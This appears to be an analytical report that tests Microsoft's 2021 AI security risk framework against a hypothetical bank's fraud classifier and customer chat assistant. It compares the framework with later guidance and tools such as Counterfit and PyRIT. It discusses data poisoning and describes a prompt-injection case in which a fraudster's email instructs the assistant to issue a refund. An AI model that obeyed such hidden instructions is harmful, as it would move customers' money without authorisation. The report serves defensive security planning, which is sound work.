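| Control | Finding | Owner | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Recent payments go into the training set without review | Machine learning engineer | Wait ten days for disputes, leave out automatic declines and screen the rest for unusual patterns |
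| Data access and integrity | The bank stores hashes, but the training job ignores them | Machine learning engineer | Make the job stop if a hash does not match |
| Model training | Engineers split payments at random for validation | AI researcher | Repeat validation in time order with a ten-day gap |
| Model versioning | Each new classifier overwrites the last | Machine learning engineer | Keep every version and log its number with each decision |
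| Incident management | Logs are in one place, but the playbook does not cover the classifier | Security analyst | Write and rehearse a response to suspected poisoning |

The bank should probably start with versioning, which takes little effort. Without it, the bank could not investigate an incident or go back to a clean model. Reviewing recent payments will take longest, because somebody has to define what counts as an unusual pattern and keep revising that definition as fraud changes.

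### Declined guidance and repeat assessments

Microsoft accepts that organisations will have legitimate business reasons for not following some of the guidance, and suggests they document what they leave out. It is stricter about datasets that violate policy, which need a written reason and management's approval. Requiring both for every departure from the guidance would be sensible.

The bank might try adversarial retraining and find that the classifier then misses too much ordinary fraud. In that case, it could decline the guidance, record the test results and the manager who approved the decision, and set a date to review it. As a compensating control, it could limit the number of attempts on each card and have analysts review payments that the classifier only just approved.

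Microsoft has no method for judging whether a compensating control is good enough. Huang and colleagues have one in their own framework. They divide the controls behind each defence into mandatory ones and compensating alternatives, and score each from 0 to 3. The strength of the defence is then

min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score).

If the mandatory controls score 2 and 3 and the alternatives score 0 and 3, the defence gets a 2. One good alternative is enough, but it cannot make up for a missing mandatory control. When Huang and colleagues tried a stricter version that allowed no alternatives, all five software projects they assessed got the worst possible score, both before and after improvements that had cut their scores by 7 to 18 per cent under the normal rule. An assessor who refuses all compensating controls may therefore be unable to record any progress.

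Microsoft recommends repeating the assessment "annually or bi-annually", which could mean twice a year or every two years. Its current AI security advice is to repeat assessments regularly because models, usage patterns and attackers change. For a classifier that the bank retrains often, twice a year seems the better reading.

To make two assessments comparable, the bank should record the date, the model version, the dataset's hash and the evidence for each control. It should also track each control separately instead of relying on a total score. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added an automatic inventory of software components and a code scanner to two projects. In each project, only one of 54 attack techniques moved to a lower feasibility level, an improvement that would hardly show in an overall score.

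By its second assessment, the bank might have closed the hash and versioning gaps, and could show this with a training run that failed on altered data and an old model that reloaded successfully. It might have written the playbook but not yet rehearsed it, so that gap would be only partly closed. It would also have fixed validation, but the classifier would probably score lower than before because the old test was too easy. The bank should note the change of method beside the new score, or managers may think the classifier has got worse.

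## Who has used the framework, and how it fits AI systems today

The bank is hypothetical, and no real organisation appears to have published an assessment done with Microsoft's framework. Companies have good reason to keep such assessments private, because a gap analysis lists their weaknesses. But researchers could have tried the framework on open-source systems, as Huang and colleagues did with their own method on five projects, and nobody seems to have done so. The public evidence of uptake consists of one endorsement, a few citations and the separate record of Counterfit.

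### Endorsement and citation

Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), the post that announced the framework, includes an endorsement from Jack Molloy, a senior security engineer at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). He welcomed the framework and added, "We already implement best practices found in this framework".

Microsoft published this statement on the day it released the framework, so Molloy could not have been describing results from the published version. The word "already" also suggests that BCG's engineers followed these practices before the release, in which case the framework did not change what they did. The statement does give some support to Microsoft's claim that it was adapting existing practice, because at least one large firm recognised its own methods in the document. Microsoft reprints the quotation in the framework, which has no other outside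 testimonial.

Citations of the framework show only that people know about it. Huang and colleagues list it among eight existing approaches. They say it assesses different attacks separately to some extent, while the guidance from NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not.

Saad (2025), a member of Microsoft's staff, doesn't mention the framework in *Secure AI by Design Series*, which traces the company's work on AI security from 2002 through the 2019 taxonomy and Counterfit to the present. For governance, he points readers to NIST's AI risk framework and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI.

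### Counterfit's record

There is more evidence that people have used Counterfit. In March 2023 Microsoft and MITRE announced that they had built it into two of MITRE's tools, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft and Mitre Collaborating on AI and Machine Learning Security Tools*. Caldera automates attacks that imitate a particular kind of adversary. Arsenal carries out techniques from the ATLAS catalogue, using Counterfit as its library of attacks, and is meant for security staff without deep knowledge of machine learning. This is the strongest evidence that either the framework or the tool has been adopted, because another organisation built working software on Counterfit. However, MITRE was already Microsoft's partner on ATLAS, and the announcement does not include how many people used the result.

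Counterfit also appears in the further reading of *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC and the US cyber agency CISA issued in November 2023 with partners from 16 other countries. It is one of six open-source projects listed there for testing the security of AI models. The further reading also includes frameworks for managing AI risk from NIST and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but not Microsoft's. Microsoft contributed to the guidelines, so it could have suggested its framework, but there is no public record of whether it did. The agencies state that a listing is not an endorsement.

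The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists Counterfit in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, again without vetting or endorsing it. People can submit examples of how they have used each tool, but in November 2026 the catalogue had none for Counterfit.

Interest in Counterfit has continued, judging roughly by its stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, counted 842 stars in March 2025, and the OECD's entry showed 942 in November 2026. Development had slowed, however. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded no code changes since 4 October 2023, and 24 issues were open. Counterfit may still work, but the libraries it depends on may have changed, so the bank should check that it installs and runs before planning a test around it.

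In 2024, Microsoft released a second testing tool, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It can generate malicious prompts to test whether a model will break its rules. Saad still recommends both tools. They do different jobs, so PyRIT can't replace Counterfit for testing the bank's fraud classifier.

Researchers also still cite Counterfit, for example in *AVISE* (2026), a paper on evaluating the security of AI systems. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) groups it with tools for traditional machine learning and describes it as too complex for non-experts who need routine tests. That paper promotes a competing product that takes instructions in ordinary language, so its criticism warrants some scepticism, but the crashes Embrace The Red reported in Counterfit's first release give the criticism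 some support.

### Rosenquist's criticism

In *Microsoft's New AI Risk Assessment Framework*, Rosenquist (2025) judged the framework a reasonable foundation for securing large language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt. He thought it fell short for more advanced systems, especially agents, which use these models to take actions like sending emails or changing records.

Matthew Rosenquist, a security strategist, posted about the framework in August 2025 and described it as recently introduced, although it was more than three and a half years old. He linked to a PDF numbered version 4.1.4, but the number alone does not show when Microsoft last revised the text. Microsoft called it "a living framework" at launch, but the Learn page shows little sign of revision. In June 2026 the page had no revision date, was still based on the superseded edition of ISO 27001 and still contained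 its drafting faults.

Rosenquist used the framework to illustrate how security guidance can become outdated before anyone implements it. Microsoft wrote it about a year before ChatGPT was released, so it understandably does not cover agents built on language models. It is fairer to criticise Microsoft for leaving the framework online without telling readers what it omits.

Rosenquist did not name the controls he found lacking. His view can still be tested by giving the bank a second AI system.

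### A chat assistant at the bank

Suppose the bank pays for access to another company's language model and uses it to build an assistant that answers customers' questions from the bank's documents. Some of the framework's controls are easy to apply here. The documents are data, so they need an owner, a sensitivity label and a place on the list of trusted sources, and the bank can use hashes to detect tampering.

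Access controls and logs are as important now as they were in 2021. According to Redmondmag, Microsoft's AI red team reported in 2023 that it had found poor encryption, badly configured workspaces and overly broad permissions on the storage accounts that held models and training data. Anyone working through the framework's data and network controls would have a good chance of finding problems like these.

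The controls on training are harder to apply because the bank did not train the model. It cannot list the sources of the training data, keep a copy of the data or check how the supplier validated the model. Most of the framework's controls apply before deployment, and the supplier does most of that work. Taken literally, the rule on untracked training data would force the bank to withdraw the assistant immediately, because the bank cannot match the model to a known dataset.

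Rosenquist's "reasonable foundation" is therefore a generous description for a company that rents its model, but more accurate for one that trains a model further on its own data, because that company has datasets and training runs to control.

Now suppose the bank also lets the assistant read customers' emails, freeze cards and issue refunds. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an email telling the assistant to send a refund. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them. The assistant would issue the refund under its own user account, with permissions the bank had given it, so rules about which employees may see which data would not prevent the attack.

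The closest match in the framework is a guideline in the controls on data collection, which says that "Input data should be validated and trusted via management approval" before use. An assessor could still read it as a ban on unvetted emails, but managers cannot approve every message from a customer.

Rosenquist was right about agents, since none of the 16 controls specifically covers hostile instructions, the actions a model can take through connected tools, or the identity an agent uses. The bank could extend the rules on separate accounts and role-based access by giving the assistant its own account with few rights, but it would still have to find guidance elsewhere on limiting refunds.

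### Where other guidance fills the gaps

In guidelines published in November 2023, less than two years after Microsoft released the framework, NCSC and CISA named prompt injection and advised developers to restrict the actions that AI components can trigger.

The UK government's 2025 guide to its voluntary code of practice on AI security, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, is more detailed. It applies the same requirements to four kinds of system, including a chatbot and a fraud-detection model. For chatbots connected to other systems, Sotiropoulos suggests listing every connection and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm they could do. He also recommends considering what would happen if the chatbot used its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. The bank could do all this before giving the assistant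 access to any accounts.

For the fraud-detection model, Sotiropoulos recommends training staff to recognise poisoning, evasion, extraction, inversion, inference and supply-chain attacks. The first five are the rows of Microsoft's sample matrix, so the 2021 list still suits the bank's model. However, Sotiropoulos gives poisoning a high priority, unlike Microsoft's sample ratings.

Microsoft has also written seven new controls for the AI section of version 2 of its cloud security benchmark, a set of recommendations for users of its Azure cloud. Microsoft labels them all "must have", whereas under the 2021 framework each organisation decides how much a control matters. The table applies the seven controls to the bank's assistant.

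| Benchmark control | Example for the assistant | Nearest match in the 2021 framework |
|---|---|---|
| AI-1: approved models | Block any model that is not on an approved list | Management approval of the choice of model |
| AI-2: content filtering | Screen customers' prompts and the assistant's replies | Review of collected data |
| AI-3: safety meta-prompts | Give the model standing instructions to reject attempts to override its rules | None |
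| AI-4: least privilege for agents | Give the assistant its own identity and only the permissions it needs | Role-based access to datasets |
| AI-5: human approval | Have an employee confirm large refunds | None for actions taken by a model |
| AI-6: monitoring | Raise an alert when someone attempts prompt injection | General logging and log review |
| AI-7: continuous red teaming | Simulate attacks every month or quarter | Formal testing of new systems and versions |

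For an agent, least privilege and human approval are probably the most important controls. Filters and standing instructions are meant to stop an attacker from manipulating the model, but a well-written injection may get past both. If the assistant has no permission to send more than £50, it cannot do so even after a successful injection. Human approval offers similar protection as long as the employee reads the request properly. Microsoft warns about reviewer fatigue and suggests reserving approval for high-impact actions and low-confidence answers.

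The benchmark also improves on the framework's format by giving each control a worked example, a list of related attack techniques and a mapping to other standards, including the 2022 edition of ISO 27001. In the example for approved models, staff try to deploy an approved model and an unapproved one to check that the system blocks the unapproved one. The benchmark still has mistakes. For example, it gives prompt injection one ATLAS number under content filtering and another under safety meta-prompts, so an assessor should look up the technique by name.

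The benchmark's AI section is less useful for the fraud classifier. It has little on collecting training data or validating models, and its examples rely heavily on Azure products, which Microsoft deliberately kept out of the framework's controls. The bank would do best to use the framework for the classifier and the benchmark for the assistant. It would have to combine the two itself, because the benchmark's AI section does not mention the framework. The section also does not mention Counterfit, although it recommends PyRIT and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the libraries that Counterfit runs.

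In February 2026 Microsoft described how it was extending its Security Development Lifecycle to AI, again without referring to the 2021 document. It listed six areas of work: threat modelling, observability, protection of AI memory, agent identity and access, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. Neither the framework nor the benchmark's AI section has a control dedicated to memory or shutdown. Both matter for the bank's assistant, because an attacker might plant a false instruction in the information it keeps between conversations, and the bank would need a safe way to stop the assistant partway through a series of refunds. The announcement was only an outline, but Microsoft promised practical guidance on each area in the following months.

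Microsoft's description of the problem has also changed. In 2021 it argued that existing software security practices were relevant and could be adapted. By 2026 it was warning that AI systems collapse the trust boundaries of conventional software and that traditional threat models do not account for prompt injection. Its practical advice has changed less. Microsoft's guidance on adopting cloud services still tells organisations to start with their established threat-modelling method. For risks specific to AI, it refers them to ATLAS and to a list from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and says these should "supplement, not replace" what they already have.
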